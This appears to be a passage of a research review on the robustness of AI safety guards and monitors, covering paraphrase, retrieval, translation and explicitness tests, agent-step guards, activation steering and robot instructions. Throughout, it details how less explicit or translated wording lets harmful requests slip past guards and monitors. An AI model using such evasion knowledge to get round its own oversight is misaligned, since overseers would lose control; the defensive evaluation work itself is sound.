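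Both ShieldGemma guards and the smaller Granite Guardian improved in every range. The other three guards flipped their labels more often in the confidently safe range after training. If that range again holds most of the responses, they probably became less consistent overall. Some of these flips may be correct, because an overly dramatic paraphrase can make a statement more hostile.

The evidence of transfer is better for reward models, which score the quality of a chat model's answers. *reWordBench* (2025) reports that reward models trained to score paraphrases alike also became more robust to transformations very different from paraphrasing. The paper compares accuracy on original and transformed inputs, so a model can't do well by giving every answer the same score.

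### Paraphrases of prompts known to be harmless

A paraphrase test can avoid the problem of missing labels by starting with texts whose correct label is known. Punjabi (2026), in *Auditing LLM Jailbreak Detectors as Hypothesis Tests*, paraphrased 150 harmless prompts from XSTest and the hard part of OR-Bench. At their default thresholds, five guards from five vendors flagged between 5% and 92% of the paraphrases. These are false-positive rates, not flip rates, so they include prompts that a guard flagged in every version. Both benchmarks also consist of prompts chosen to sound harmful, which makes high rates less surprising.

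Punjabi's repair uses the scores of a prompt's paraphrases to set a separate threshold for that prompt. It lowered false-positive rates on harmless prompts to between 11% and 23%, but detection on JailbreakBench also fell, from 36–100% to 10–42%. Llama Guard 4 still detected 42% of attacks, while the other four guards detected only 10% to 14%. Those four guards' detection rates are no better than their false-positive rates, so the repair seems to have removed nearly all of their ability to tell attacks from harmless prompts.

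### Adding retrieved documents

Guards should also ignore harmless text placed around a request. Many applications use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which searches a collection of documents and adds the best matches to the user's query. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether adding harmless documents changes a guard's verdict. The guards were Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4 and two general-purpose OpenAI models prompted to act as guards, GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B.

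The researchers collected 6,795 harmful queries and added five Wikipedia passages to each. For guards that check inputs, they compared the verdicts on each query with and without the passages. For guards that check outputs, they kept the response the same and changed only whether the accompanying query included the passages. The flip rate is the share of items whose verdict changed. Each item has only one comparison, so this rate doesn't have the set-size problem of the paraphrase test.

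She and colleagues also divided flips into corrections, where a wrong verdict became right, and new errors, where a right verdict became wrong.

| Test | Average flip rate | New errors, as a share of flips |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful queries, input check | 10.9% | 72% |
| Responses to harmful queries, output check | 8.4% | 64% (150 flips labelled by hand) |
| Harmless queries, input check | about 14% | 33% |

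For harmful queries, a new error means the guard now misses something it had caught. Llama Guard 4 had the highest flip rate when checking inputs, at 24%, and about 90% of its flips were new errors. On the 1,569 harmless queries, which also came from XSTest and OR-Bench, most flips were corrections. The documents seem to have made the guards more likely to answer "safe" regardless of the query, which reduced false alarms and increased misses.

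She et al. suggest that the guards may associate informative, encyclopaedic text with safety, which would be a surface-form shortcut, or may default to "safe" when the input becomes more complicated. Adding equally long harmless text in another style, such as casual conversation, would help to distinguish between these explanations.

The documents were mostly on the same topic as the query. Random Wikipedia passages caused fewer flips than these documents for three of the five input guards and more for the other two, so relevance had no consistent effect. The number of documents made little difference. GPT-oss-20B, the least consistent output guard, changed 12.4% of its verdicts with one document and 15.5% with eight.

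Given that pattern, the documents may not be the only cause of the flips. The template used to insert them also tells the model to answer the question using its own knowledge and the documents. The plain queries had no template, so some of the flips may come from these instructions. Testing the template without any documents would show whether they do.

Neither of the two repairs tested helped much. Having GPT-oss-120B reason for longer lowered its flip rate by about 0.5 percentage points on inputs and 1.5 on outputs. Telling the guards to ignore retrieved documents reduced flips for three of the five input guards and all five output guards, but it increased the share of flips that were new errors for four of the input guards. A simpler way to check user requests is to give the guard the query without the documents, since the application already knows which part the user wrote. The documents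 would then need a separate check for planted instructions.

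## Translation tests of guards for AI agents

An AI agent carries out a request by calling tools, for example to read an email, look up a hotel or send a payment. A step-level guard checks each call before it runs and blocks those that look unsafe. The guard reads the user's request, the proposed call, and the record of the agent's earlier thoughts, actions and tool outputs. It needs the request because the same payment could follow from the user's instructions or from an attacker's instructions in a planted email.

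Users write in many languages, but the published prompts and benchmarks for these guards are in English. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, tested whether the language of the request affects the verdict. They translated only the request and left the record, the proposed call and its label unchanged. The call is as safe or unsafe as before, so the verdict should stay the same. In the paraphrase tests of guard models, by contrast, rewording the judged text could change the correct label.

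### LinguaGuardBench and its controls

The benchmark, LinguaGuardBench, has 58 requests and 1,220 labelled steps (868 safe and 352 unsafe) from simulated banking, Slack, travel and office tasks. Gemini 3.8 Flash translated the requests into German, French, Turkish, Swahili and Amharic, which range from having a lot of available data to having very little. The translations had to keep file names, dates and amounts unchanged, and could not add urgency or permission.

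As controls, Demirkiran and Ernstberger made six English rewordings of each request. A person wrote one, Gemini wrote four in different styles, and the sixth added typing errors. They also made a placebo edit that changed only the spaces. They ran cloud-hosted guards three times to see how much the verdicts varied between runs.

The researchers used Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to check that rewriting the requests had not changed the task. A person also read all the rewritten requests except those in Swahili and Amharic, which nobody on the team could read. For those two languages, they relied on the models' judgements and on translations back into English. They corrected four Amharic requests, including one in which "highest-rated" had become "highly rated".

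The 19 guards include frontier models, open general-purpose models, and four models trained specifically to judge agents: TS-Guard, ShieldAgent, Safiron and AgentDoG. One of the 19 is a control version of Gemini 3.8 Flash that never receives the request.

### Subtracting the placebo flips

The flip rate here is the share of verdicts that differ from the verdict on the original English request, with one comparison per verdict. The placebo-adjusted flip rate is

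adjusted rate = flip rate after translation − flip rate after the placebo edit

Across 1,220 steps, for example, TS-Guard changed 9.3% of its verdicts (about 113) when the request was in Turkish and 4.5% (about 55) when only the spaces changed. Subtracting the second rate, which serves as the placebo, gives an adjusted rate of 4.8 percentage points, or 58 or 59 changed verdicts.

The placebo correction can be large. The open model gpt-oss-120b changed 12.7% of its verdicts after the placebo edit and between 12.4% and 14.9% after the English rewordings, so without the placebo it would have looked very sensitive to wording.

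The table shows average adjusted rates, in percentage points, for nine guards with fewer than 13 billion parameters. It leaves out one very small model that blocked almost nothing. The English column averages each guard's rate over all six rewordings.

| Guards | English rewordings | French | German | Turkish | Swahili | Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five general models | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
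| Four purpose-built guards | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.4 | 4.3 | 6.4 | 6.2 |
| All nine | 1.4 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 3.1 | 4.2 | 4.4 |

Demirkiran and Ernstberger conclude that guards are more sensitive to language than to wording. No general-purpose guard exceeded its placebo rate by more than 1.4 points on average across the English rewordings. But translation into French changed the small guards' verdicts about as often as rewording in English did, so the conclusion depends mostly on the results for the other languages.

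The effect was larger for languages with less data. Amharic is the only one of the five not written in Latin script, but Swahili had almost the same effect, so script can't be the main cause. Relatedness to English could also explain the pattern, since French and German are the two languages closest to it, and five languages are too few to separate relatedness from the amount of data.

### Blocked safe steps and missed attacks

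A flip can correct an error as well as cause one, so the next table shows how translation into Turkish and Amharic changed the false-positive rate (FPR) and recall of seven guards, in percentage points. ShieldAgent and Safiron judge the whole record up to the proposed call, so their error rates aren't directly comparable with those of the other guards.

| Guard | English FPR | FPR change: Turkish, Amharic | English recall | Recall change: Turkish, Amharic |
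|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1.2% | 0.0, 0.0 | 97.7% | 0.0, 0.0 |
| Nemotron 3.5 30B | 33.8% | +4.1, +5.0 | 97.7% | +0.3, +1.7 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 30.3% | +2.0, +2.8 | 100% | 0.0, 0.0 |
| Nemotron Nano 9B | 17.2% | −0.6, −1.4 | 54.0% | −4.3, −7.4 |
| Safiron 8B | 18.3% | +0.2, −0.6 | 41.2% | −3.4, −3.1 |
| TS-Guard 7.6B | 7.1% | +2.8, +1.8 | 89.2% | −3.1, +0.3 |
| ShieldAgent 7B | 43.8% | −3.8, −3.8 | 91.8% | −1.4, +1.7 |

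Net changes can understate how unstable a guard is. In Turkish, TS-Guard blocked about 24 more safe steps and missed about 11 more attacks. These net increases account for only about 35 of its 113 flips, because the rest cancelled each other out.

Open guards with 12 to 30 billion parameters tended to block more safe steps, and every statistically significant loss of recall was in a guard with fewer than 10 billion. Demirkiran and Ernstberger call this a tendency, not a threshold. Size may not be the cause, because the guards that lost the most recall were already missing many attacks in English. Two of the smallest guards, Qwen 3.5 4B and AgentDoG 4B, caught at least 98.9% of attacks in English and lost no recall in any language. Translation may mostly affect recall when a guard is already close to letting many attacks through.

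The frontier guards' verdicts hardly changed under translation. Claude Sonnet 5's adjusted flip rate was at most 1.1 points in any language tested, and GLM 5.2's only significant change was a 1.1-point fall in false positives on French. But Demirkiran and Ernstberger tested neither model on Swahili or Amharic, so the evidence that frontier guards are stable in those languages comes only from Gemini.

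### Flips concentrated in a few requests

A request for the highest-rated hotel in Paris accounts for 26 of the 1,220 steps. Translating it into Turkish raised the share of those steps that TS-Guard blocked from 12% to 92%. These 21 flips are nearly a fifth of all TS-Guard's Turkish flips, though the request is only one of 58. Verdicts also often flipped on long requests that list several tasks, across guards and languages. For one such request, translation into Swahili lowered the share of steps that TS-Guard blocked from 92% to 33%.

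These cases may not be typical of their languages. Each request has six English rewordings but only one translation per language, so an unusual phrase in the Turkish hotel request could have caused the jump. Testing several translations of each request would help separate the effect of the language from that of a particular wording. The study's confidence intervals are also probably too narrow, as Demirkiran and Ernstberger acknowledge, because they were calculated as if the 589 agent runs were independent, even though many share a request.

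### Stability without using the request

Gemini 3.8 Flash was the most accurate guard and had an adjusted flip rate of zero in every language. But the control version, which never received the request, gave the same verdict in all 3,660 comparisons on the original data. Because Gemini could reach its verdicts on this benchmark without the request, its stability under translation does not show whether it understands requests in Turkish or Amharic.

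The agent's record often makes the request redundant. In about 60% of steps, the agent's earlier record or current thoughts contain at least 60% of the request's content words. A guard may also be able to recognise unsafe calls from the tool outputs that led to them. The rule that flags every step with an outside-source tag doesn't use the request either, and it catches every attack in what appears to be the same set of steps.

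Some open guards have error rates very similar to that rule's. Qwen 3.8 27B, for example, also catches every attack, and its false-positive rate is 35%, compared with 37% for the rule. Translation hardly changed its verdicts. It may be relying on the tag, but similar totals don't prove that it flags the same steps as the rule. Comparing their verdicts step by step would be an easy way to check.

If a guard ignores the user's request, an attacker can't exploit the request's language, but the guard also can't tell whether the user authorised an action unless the record shows it. A sensitivity test would change the request so that the proposed call is no longer authorised, keep the call and the record the same, and check that the verdict changes. A guard that ignores the request will fail because its verdict won't change.

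### Is the problem a mismatch between languages?

Demirkiran and Ernstberger predicted before the experiment that flips would occur mostly at steps where the record does not restate the request, because the guard would then have to rely on the translation. The results were mixed. The table gives adjusted flip rates in percentage points.

| Guard | Record restates the request | Record does not restate it |
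|---|---|---|
| TS-Guard | 4.1 | 2.4 |
| Safiron | 4.0 | 1.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Nemotron 3.5 30B | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| AgentDoG | 2.4 | 7.2 |

The researchers suggest that guards like TS-Guard may treat a language mismatch as suspicious, for example when the request is in Turkish but the agent's thoughts restate it in English. For guards like Nemotron 3.5, they suggest that a request in another language looks suspicious in itself when nothing in the record confirms it.

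Both explanations were formed after the results were known, and together they could account for almost any pattern. When the request was only reworded in English, TS-Guard and Claude still flipped more often on steps that restate it, so the effect doesn't require a difference in language. These steps also tend to come later in a run, where the guards might be less stable for other reasons.

The explanation points to a limitation of translating only the request, which keeps everything else constant but creates a record in two languages. Translating the agent's restatements as well would show how much of the effect comes from the mix of languages. If verdicts then flipped less often, the guards would probably handle a conversation entirely in Turkish better than these results suggest.

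### Language effects on refusal

In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) studied the related question of whether chat models refuse harmful prompts less reliably in some languages. They collected 1.9 million responses to MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful prompts in ten languages, from 61 configurations of Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, GPT and Grok models. A configuration is a model with particular settings for how randomly it chooses words. GPT-5.2 judged whether each response was safe.

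An overall rate of unsafe responses can't show whether a failure comes from the model, the language or the prompt. Zhang and colleagues therefore used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates students' ability and questions' difficulty together. Their equation for the probability of a safe response is

P(safe) = σ(αᵢ × [(θⱼ + δⱼL) − (βᵢ + γL + τᵢL)])

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) converts any number to a probability. The terms are:

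- θⱼ is how safe model j is in general, and δⱼL adjusts this for language L.
- βᵢ is how hard prompt i is to handle safely in English.
- γL is the extra difficulty of language L across all prompts.
- τᵢL is any further difficulty of prompt i in language L.
- αᵢ is how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones.

The three terms that depend on language, δ, γ and τ, are zero in English. If α = 1, θ = 1 and β = −1, the probability of a safe response in English is σ(2), or 88%. If another language has δ = −0.2, γ = 0.3 and τ = 1.5, the probability falls to σ(0), or 50%. Most of the fall comes from τ, the term for that particular prompt in that language.

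The data alone can't fully separate γ from τ, since making every prompt harder has the same effect as making the language harder. Zhang and colleagues therefore assumed that most values of τ are small, especially those for 40 prompts that seemed to behave similarly across languages. Which gaps are largest depends partly on the choice of English as the baseline. When the researchers used other languages instead, the lists of the 100 largest gaps overlapped by only 38% on average.

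### Translation quality as a confound

A guard's verdict can rightly change when a bad translation alters the meaning of a request. One Bengali translation turned a question about starting a car without the key into one about warming the car up. Answering the Bengali version is harmless, so a different response to it is not a safety failure.

Native speakers checked 945 translations into Chinese, Thai and Bengali. They rated 40 as poor or unintelligible and noticed problems in another 66. Automatic measures of translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ across prompts and languages. Bad translations mattered much more among the 50 largest gaps, where six involved severe mistranslations, compared with about two expected by chance.

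Mistranslation is therefore unlikely to explain the average language gap in this study, but it can easily explain a striking example. This matters for LinguaGuardBench because a few requests produce many of its flips. Its checks were careful, but they were weakest for Swahili and Amharic, the languages with the largest effects.

Accurate translations can also change how a prompt comes across. Native speakers examined 30 prompts with perfect translations and very large gaps, and thought 12 involved a concept or framing that didn't carry over well, such as a reference to a US Social Security number. Zhang and colleagues treat this as only a possible cause because the sample is small.

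### Models that are least safe in English

English was the least safe language for 22 of the 61 configurations. These were all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek configurations and two of the five Claude configurations. Grok gave unsafe responses to 22.0% of prompts in English but 12.3% in Bengali. GPT models more often followed the expected pattern and were least safe in Swahili or Javanese.

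Zhang and colleagues checked whether Grok's results arose because it didn't understand the other languages well enough to give harmful help. They had another model look for signs of this, and it found them in only 2.2% of Grok's responses. Removing those responses changed the unsafe rates by less than one point. The reversal also appeared in 22 of 53 configurations on XSafety, another multilingual benchmark.

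MultiJail is meant to contain only harmful prompts, so a model could look safer in Bengali because it refuses more requests of all kinds, harmful or not. Mid-sized agent guards similarly blocked more safe steps after translation. Running Grok on harmless Bengali prompts would show whether it recognises harm better in Bengali or just refuses more often.

### Guards trained on many languages

An obvious fix is to train guards on more languages. Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025) did this in *PolyGuard*, using 1.91 million examples in 17 languages. About 1.47 million come from machine translations of WildGuardMix, and the rest are real conversations with chatbots. PolyGuard reached an F1 of 87.1% at detecting harmful prompts in a translated version of WildGuard's test set, compared with 68.0% for Llama Guard 3. On another dataset, its F1 was 87.9% in English and 83.0% in translation.

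Translation keeps the original labels, so PolyGuard's training data probably contain WildGuardMix's shortcuts in all 17 languages. The translated test set would not reveal this, because it comes from the same source. People rated the translations 81 out of 100 on average. Removing the poor ones helped one version of PolyGuard and hurt another. Kumar and colleagues suggest that training on some poor text may help a guard handle the poor text in benchmarks.

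There is some evidence that training can transfer to new languages. *CREST* (2025) reports that one of its guards had nearly the same average F1 on low-resource languages outside its training data as on the languages it was trained on.

Guards often do much worse on data written directly in each language. For *BabelSafe*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) had language models write prompts in 13 language settings, based on local AI regulations. PolyGuard caught 67% of the simple unsafe prompts but only 21% after the researchers rewrote them as professional or bureaucratic inquiries. The 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard, which supports 119 languages, fell from 44% to 4%.

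This drop isn't good evidence of a language effect, because the rewriting changed the style and context of the prompts and English is one of the 13 settings. Local regulations may also prohibit things that the guards' policies allow. Zhao and colleagues' larger guard caught 97% of the rewritten prompts, but it was trained on data from the same benchmark and received the relevant rule with each prompt.

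Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, provide better evidence about differences between languages. They used HateCheck and its multilingual version, whose examples native speakers wrote or checked, to test whether guards score hateful statements without slurs or profanity higher than harmless texts that resemble hate speech. The table shows AUROC for five of the 11 languages. The last column averages native speakers' accuracy on hateful examples and on harmless ones, which is comparable to AUROC for a yes-or-no judgement.

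| Language | Qwen3Guard 0.6B | Qwen3Guard 8B | PolyGuard 7B | Native speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| Dutch | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| German | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| Arabic | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Hindi in Latin script | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.92 |

The larger guards did much better than the small one in nine languages but remained close to chance in Arabic and Hindi. PolyGuard's training data include both languages, so training on a language does not guarantee good results in it. The Hindi result may have more to do with script, since the machine-translated training examples are presumably in Devanagari, the usual script for Hindi.

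These guards were built to judge requests to a chatbot, not to moderate hate speech, so their absolute scores may be unfairly low. That doesn't explain why they did so much worse in Arabic than in Dutch. In Hindi, Qwen3Guard 8B wrongly flagged 19.9% of the harmless texts, its lowest rate in any language, but it missed 77.1% of the hateful ones.

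## Requests with the same aim stated more or less openly

Paraphrase and translation change many things about a text at once. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) tried to vary only explicitness, which is how directly a request's wording states its aim. The test uses three versions of each of 647 harmful requests from three public benchmarks. The least explicit version implies the aim, the middle one states it plainly, and the most explicit one states it outright. All three ask for the same thing, so a detector that tracks meaning should give them the same verdict.

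Two Claude models had to agree that each generated version kept the original intent and that neighbouring versions differed clearly in explicitness. Two people then checked 100 sets of three versions. They judged that the versions made the same request in 97% and 100% of sets, and they picked the version intended to be least explicit in 88% and 83%. But they reproduced the full intended order in only 38% and 33% of sets (guessing would give 17%), mostly because they swapped the two more explicit versions. Comparisons with the least explicit version are therefore more reliable than comparisons between the other two.

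Authorship is a possible confound. Only 14 of the least explicit versions are original benchmark text, compared with 335 of the most explicit ones, and a language model wrote the rest. A guard might recognise benchmark prompts from its training, or respond to the language model's writing style. Comparing original and generated texts at the same level would help rule out these explanations.

### Flag rates at a fixed threshold

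Karne set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of 10,000 ordinary prompts from WildChat and kept it the same at every level. Four of the detectors are guard models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which reasons about a written policy before giving a verdict. The other three use the activations of Gemma 4 31B, the chat model the detectors are supposed to protect. The linear probe uses the activations at the last token of the request, and the attention probe learns how much weight to give each token. Latent Guard compares the last token's activations with the averages for 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts.

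| Detector | Least explicit: flagged | Middle: flagged | Most explicit: flagged | AUROC, least explicit | AUROC, most explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 15% | 77% | 94% | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3Guard | 40% | 89% | 99% | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| WildGuard | 54% | 88% | 99% | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 59% | 74% | 76% | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| Linear probe | 43% | 79% | 94% | 0.91 | 1.00 |
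| Attention probe | 45% | 94% | 99% | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Latent Guard | 44% | 72% | 87% | 0.83 | 0.98 |

Every detector flagged more requests as the wording became more explicit. Length can't explain this increase, because the least explicit versions are the longest and the middle versions are the shortest. The figures for gpt-oss-safeguard use the majority verdict from three runs, because 17% to 25% of its verdicts changed between runs.

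WildGuard had an AUROC of 0.96 on the least explicit requests but flagged only 54% of them. This is possible because AUROC compares harmful requests with all the harmless ones, most of which get low scores, while the threshold depends only on the highest-scoring 1% of them.

A simple model shows how large the difference can be. Suppose the scores of harmless texts follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and those of harmful texts follow the same curve shifted up by d. If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, then

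AUROC = Φ(d / √2) and recall at 1% false positives = Φ(d − 2.33)

With d = 3, AUROC is 0.98 and recall is 75%. If less explicit wording halves d to 1.5, AUROC falls only to 0.86, but recall falls to 20%.

Other studies have found similar gaps between AUROC and the share of unsafe cases caught at a low false-alarm rate. Llorente-Saguer reports that a guard with 9 billion parameters had an AUROC of 0.94 but a recall of 30% at a 1% false-positive rate. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, describes a probe meant to predict whether an agent will carry out a planted instruction. Its AUROC was 0.92, but at a threshold intended to give 5% false alarms it caught none of the 38 unsafe cases. This gap has a second cause. Gao calculated AUROC over single attempts but counted alarms over groups of ten attempts at the same task, and a group needs a much stricter threshold because it has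 ten chances to produce a false alarm.

### Is a less explicit request a milder one?

Missing a request matters most when the protected model would answer it, so Karne also measured recall on the 340 least explicit requests that Gemma answered in at least one of eight attempts. The guards caught between 4% (Llama Guard 3) and 55% (gpt-oss-safeguard) of these, and the three activation-based detectors caught 21% to 24%. Every detector caught a larger share of the requests that Gemma refused. Those requests may be more serious, which could explain part of the difference. The pattern held within each of eight harm categories when Karne pooled the guards, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

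Comparing versions of the same request avoids this problem. Gemma refused 344 requests in their most explicit form but answered them in a less explicit one. Of these, Llama Guard 3 missed 321 in a version that Gemma answered, while Qwen3Guard missed 245, WildGuard 177 and gpt-oss-safeguard 153. The numbers depend on which harmless prompts are used to set the threshold. When Karne used prompts from another chatbot collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M, Qwen3Guard missed 330 instead of 245.

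Karne tested whether the less explicit requests were simply milder, in which case a guard would be right to let them through. Two automated graders judged Gemma's answers against the original request instead of the reworded one. For 297 of the 344 requests (86%), both graders rated at least one answer harmful. Two people each reviewed 200 such answers and thought that nearly all of them gave the user what the original request asked for.

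This reply is good if the guard's job is to prevent harmful answers, but weaker if its job is to judge the user's intent, because people with legitimate reasons may be more likely to use the less explicit wording. A stated malicious purpose is evidence of malice, so a guard can reasonably give such a request a higher score. But it should still flag requests without that evidence if answering them would be harmful.

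A guard that ignored intent would also pass Karne's test. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) instead keeps the task fixed and changes the intent. Each of its 115 sets contains a benign, a dual-use and a malicious prompt about the same task, along with four paraphrases of the dual-use prompt. The dataset is meant for testing chat models' answers, but running guards on it would test whether they are sensitive to changes in intent.

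### Combining detectors

Karne flagged a request if either of two detectors flagged it, to test whether one could catch what the other missed. The best pair missed 108 of the 344 requests, but its false-positive rate rose to 1.8%, and gpt-oss-safeguard alone missed 116 at that rate. When Karne tightened the thresholds to keep each pair's false-positive rate at 1%, none of the 21 pairs beat gpt-oss-safeguard alone, and all seven detectors together missed 184. When Karne instead averaged two detectors' rankings, one pair improved, missing 133.

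Karne attributes this to a shared blind spot, because 15 of the 21 pairs missed more of the same requests than independent errors would predict. But the excess was at most 23 requests. Even with independent errors, the best pair would have missed about 149, only slightly fewer than the 153 that gpt-oss-safeguard missed alone. The stricter thresholds therefore seem to matter more than the overlap.

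For some probes, the blind spot may come from the protected model's own decision. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, tested 38 activation-based detectors on 15 models. They took activations either at the end of the request or just before the reply. To separate a judgement of the request from a model's decision to refuse, they used prompts that one of two models, A and B, refused and the other answered:

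Π = π_A + π_B − 1

Here π_A is the AUROC with which model A's detector predicts A's own refusals on these prompts, and π_B is the same for B. If the two detectors gave identical scores to each prompt, a π_A of 0.7 would imply a π_B of 0.3, so Π would be 0. A positive Π means that the scores follow each model's own decisions.

For Latent Guard, the median Π was 0.04 at the end of the request and 0.23 just before the reply. Mishra and colleagues conclude that Karne's explanation fits detectors that use the end of the request, as Karne's linear probe and Latent Guard do. In their tests on reworded prompts, moving Latent Guard to just before the reply raised its recall from 23% to 44% at the same false-positive rate. But a detector that follows the model's decision can't independently check that decision.

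### Changing the activations and leaving the text alone

The flag rates don't show what inside a guard links wording to the verdict. Karne investigated this in Qwen3Guard with activation steering, which changes a model's activations directly. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) classifies steering as interventional evidence, while probing shows only an association. The experiment had four steps:

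1. Run the most and least explicit versions of half the requests through the guard and record the activations at eight layers.
2. Average the differences between the two versions at each layer to get an explicitness direction, along with the typical size of the difference.
3. Take the least explicit requests in the other half that Gemma had answered, and add α times this typical difference, along the explicitness direction, to every token's activations at those layers.
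4. Check whether the guard now flags the requests.

Karne repeated this with three other directions of the same length. The first was the explicitness direction with its component along the harm direction removed, which is the difference between the guard's average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. The second came from harmless prompts written at three levels of explicitness, and the third was random. The table gives the share of requests flagged.

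| α | Explicitness | Explicitness without harm | Explicitness from harmless text | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| 0.2 | 57% | 40% | 47% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 91% | 57% | 70% | 28% |
| 1 | 100% | 85% | 96% | 26% |

The full step raised the flag rate from 26% to 100% without any change to the text. When Karne removed the harm direction, about half of the effect remained at α = 0.2 and 0.5. The direction from harmless text worked nearly as well as the original.

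The results at α = 0.5 are probably more realistic than those at α = 1. Along the guard's harm direction, the natural difference between the most explicit versions and the ones Gemma answered was 2.1 standard deviations. The guard's reading rose by 2.4 standard deviations at α = 0.5 and by 3.3 at α = 1. The full step at α = 1 may overshoot because additions at eight layers can accumulate.

Steering can also mislead by creating activations that never occur naturally. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that such activations can trigger pathways the model doesn't normally use and appear to confirm a hypothesis. Steering along the random direction shows that an arbitrary push doesn't change the verdict, but it can't rule out that the explicitness direction changes it through such pathways.

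Removing one harm direction may also leave others in the guard. Llorente-Saguer extracted harm directions from the same layer using two methods. The directions were about 73 degrees apart, and removing one left detection with the other method almost intact. So the remaining half of Karne's effect could still involve harm.

At α = 0.5, the direction from harmless text raised the guard's harm reading by 2.5 standard deviations, as much as the original direction did. This result also leaves open whether the guard represents blunt text as more harmful or the supposed harm direction partly represents bluntness. Karne treats the experiment as consistent with an explicitness shortcut, not as proof of one. Steering harmless requests in the same way would show whether the direction makes the guard flag everything or only requests on harmful subjects.

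### Training on every level of explicitness

Karne then fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on 450 of the requests and tested it on the other 197, keeping all versions of a request in the same split. The table gives averages over three training runs, with the threshold reset for each run to flag 1% of the WildChat prompts. "Key recall" is the recall on 105 held-out requests that Gemma answered in their least explicit form. The outside tests are 24 harmful test sets not used in training.

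| Training data | Key recall | Indirect harmless prompts: flagged | XSTest harmless prompts: flagged | Recall on outside tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original guard) | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 44% |
| Harmful originals, ordinary harmless prompts | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 46% |
| Harmful requests at all levels, ordinary harmless prompts | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% | 64% |
| Harmful and harmless requests at all levels | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% | 55% |
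| The same, plus OR-Bench | 91% | about 2% | 8.3% | 44% |
| The same without OR-Bench, plus harmless requests with alarming words and a penalty | 88% | 1.1% | 4.8% | 52% |

When only the harmful training requests covered all three levels, the guard learned a new shortcut in place of the old one. Indirect wording appeared almost only in harmful requests, so the guard began to flag harmless requests that were worded indirectly. Adding harmless requests at all three levels reduced those false positives from 16.1% to 1.1%, while key recall stayed at 89%.

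False positives on XSTest remained much higher than before training. Training on the original harmful requests raised them even more, so the different levels of openness don't seem to be the cause. The original requests contained alarming words, while most of the harmless training prompts didn't.

Adding 1,350 hard negatives (harmless look-alikes) from OR-Bench lowered the XSTest rate by only about one percentage point and cancelled the gain on the outside tests. Recall on persuasively worded harmful requests fell from 36% to 4%. When Karne added the same prompts to the training set that contained only harmful originals, key recall fell to 4%.

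Karne argues that the OR-Bench prompts taught the guard to treat indirect requests close to harmful subjects as safe, and that many persuasive attacks share this style. A comparison with another training set of the same size supports this. That set replaced the OR-Bench prompts with harmless requests that contain alarming words, written at all three levels. Recall on the outside tests stayed at 53%, so longer training can't explain the loss.

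Mishra and colleagues found a similar trade-off in probes trained partly on harmless prompts that sound alarming. The probes became much better at classifying such prompts as harmless. But with a threshold set on these prompts alone, a linear probe flagged 59% of harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak. The chat models refused only 4% of those requests.

The last row of Karne's table shows the results of adding both the harmless requests with alarming words and a penalty for changing the original guard's verdicts on harmless text. These additions halved the XSTest false-positive rate but lowered recall on persuasively worded requests from 36% to 23%.

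The gain on the outside tests came almost entirely from one benchmark, SORRY-Bench, variations of which make up 21 of the 24 test sets. Average recall on the other three hardly changed (68% before training on both sides, 69% after). Karne also reports that loosening the original guard's threshold to 2% false positives would have raised its outside recall to 53% without the new training, while flagging only 1.6% of XSTest. But its key recall at that threshold would have been only 45%, so training clearly helped with changes in explicitness. The held-out requests came from the same rewriting process as the training data, so this result may not fully carry over to less explicit requests that people write themselves.

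The same repair raised Llama Guard 3's key recall from 5% to 91%, but it also raised false positives on XSTest from 1.6% to 29.6%. The extra harmless requests and penalty reduced them only to 13.3%.

### Implied harm in instructions to robots

Some requests are harmful only because of their purpose. Switching on a stove is an ordinary task unless the aim is to burn someone. *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (Karne and Balaji, 2026) tested guards on instructions for vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and text into robot movements and can't refuse in words. It used five simulated kitchen tasks and 51 harmful reasons for doing them. Each reason was stated at three levels of explicitness and had a harmless control of similar length, while the task stayed the same.

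| Share of instructions flagged | Human annotators | Llama Guard 3 | Qwen3Guard | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless control | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Least explicit | 82% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Middle | 96% | 33% | 2% | 0% |
| Most explicit | 100% | 92% | 94% | 98% |

One of the two robot models, π0.5, completed the task in at least 95% of runs at every level of explicitness, so it carried out nearly every harmful instruction that went undetected. The annotators usually recognised the harm even in the least explicit instructions.

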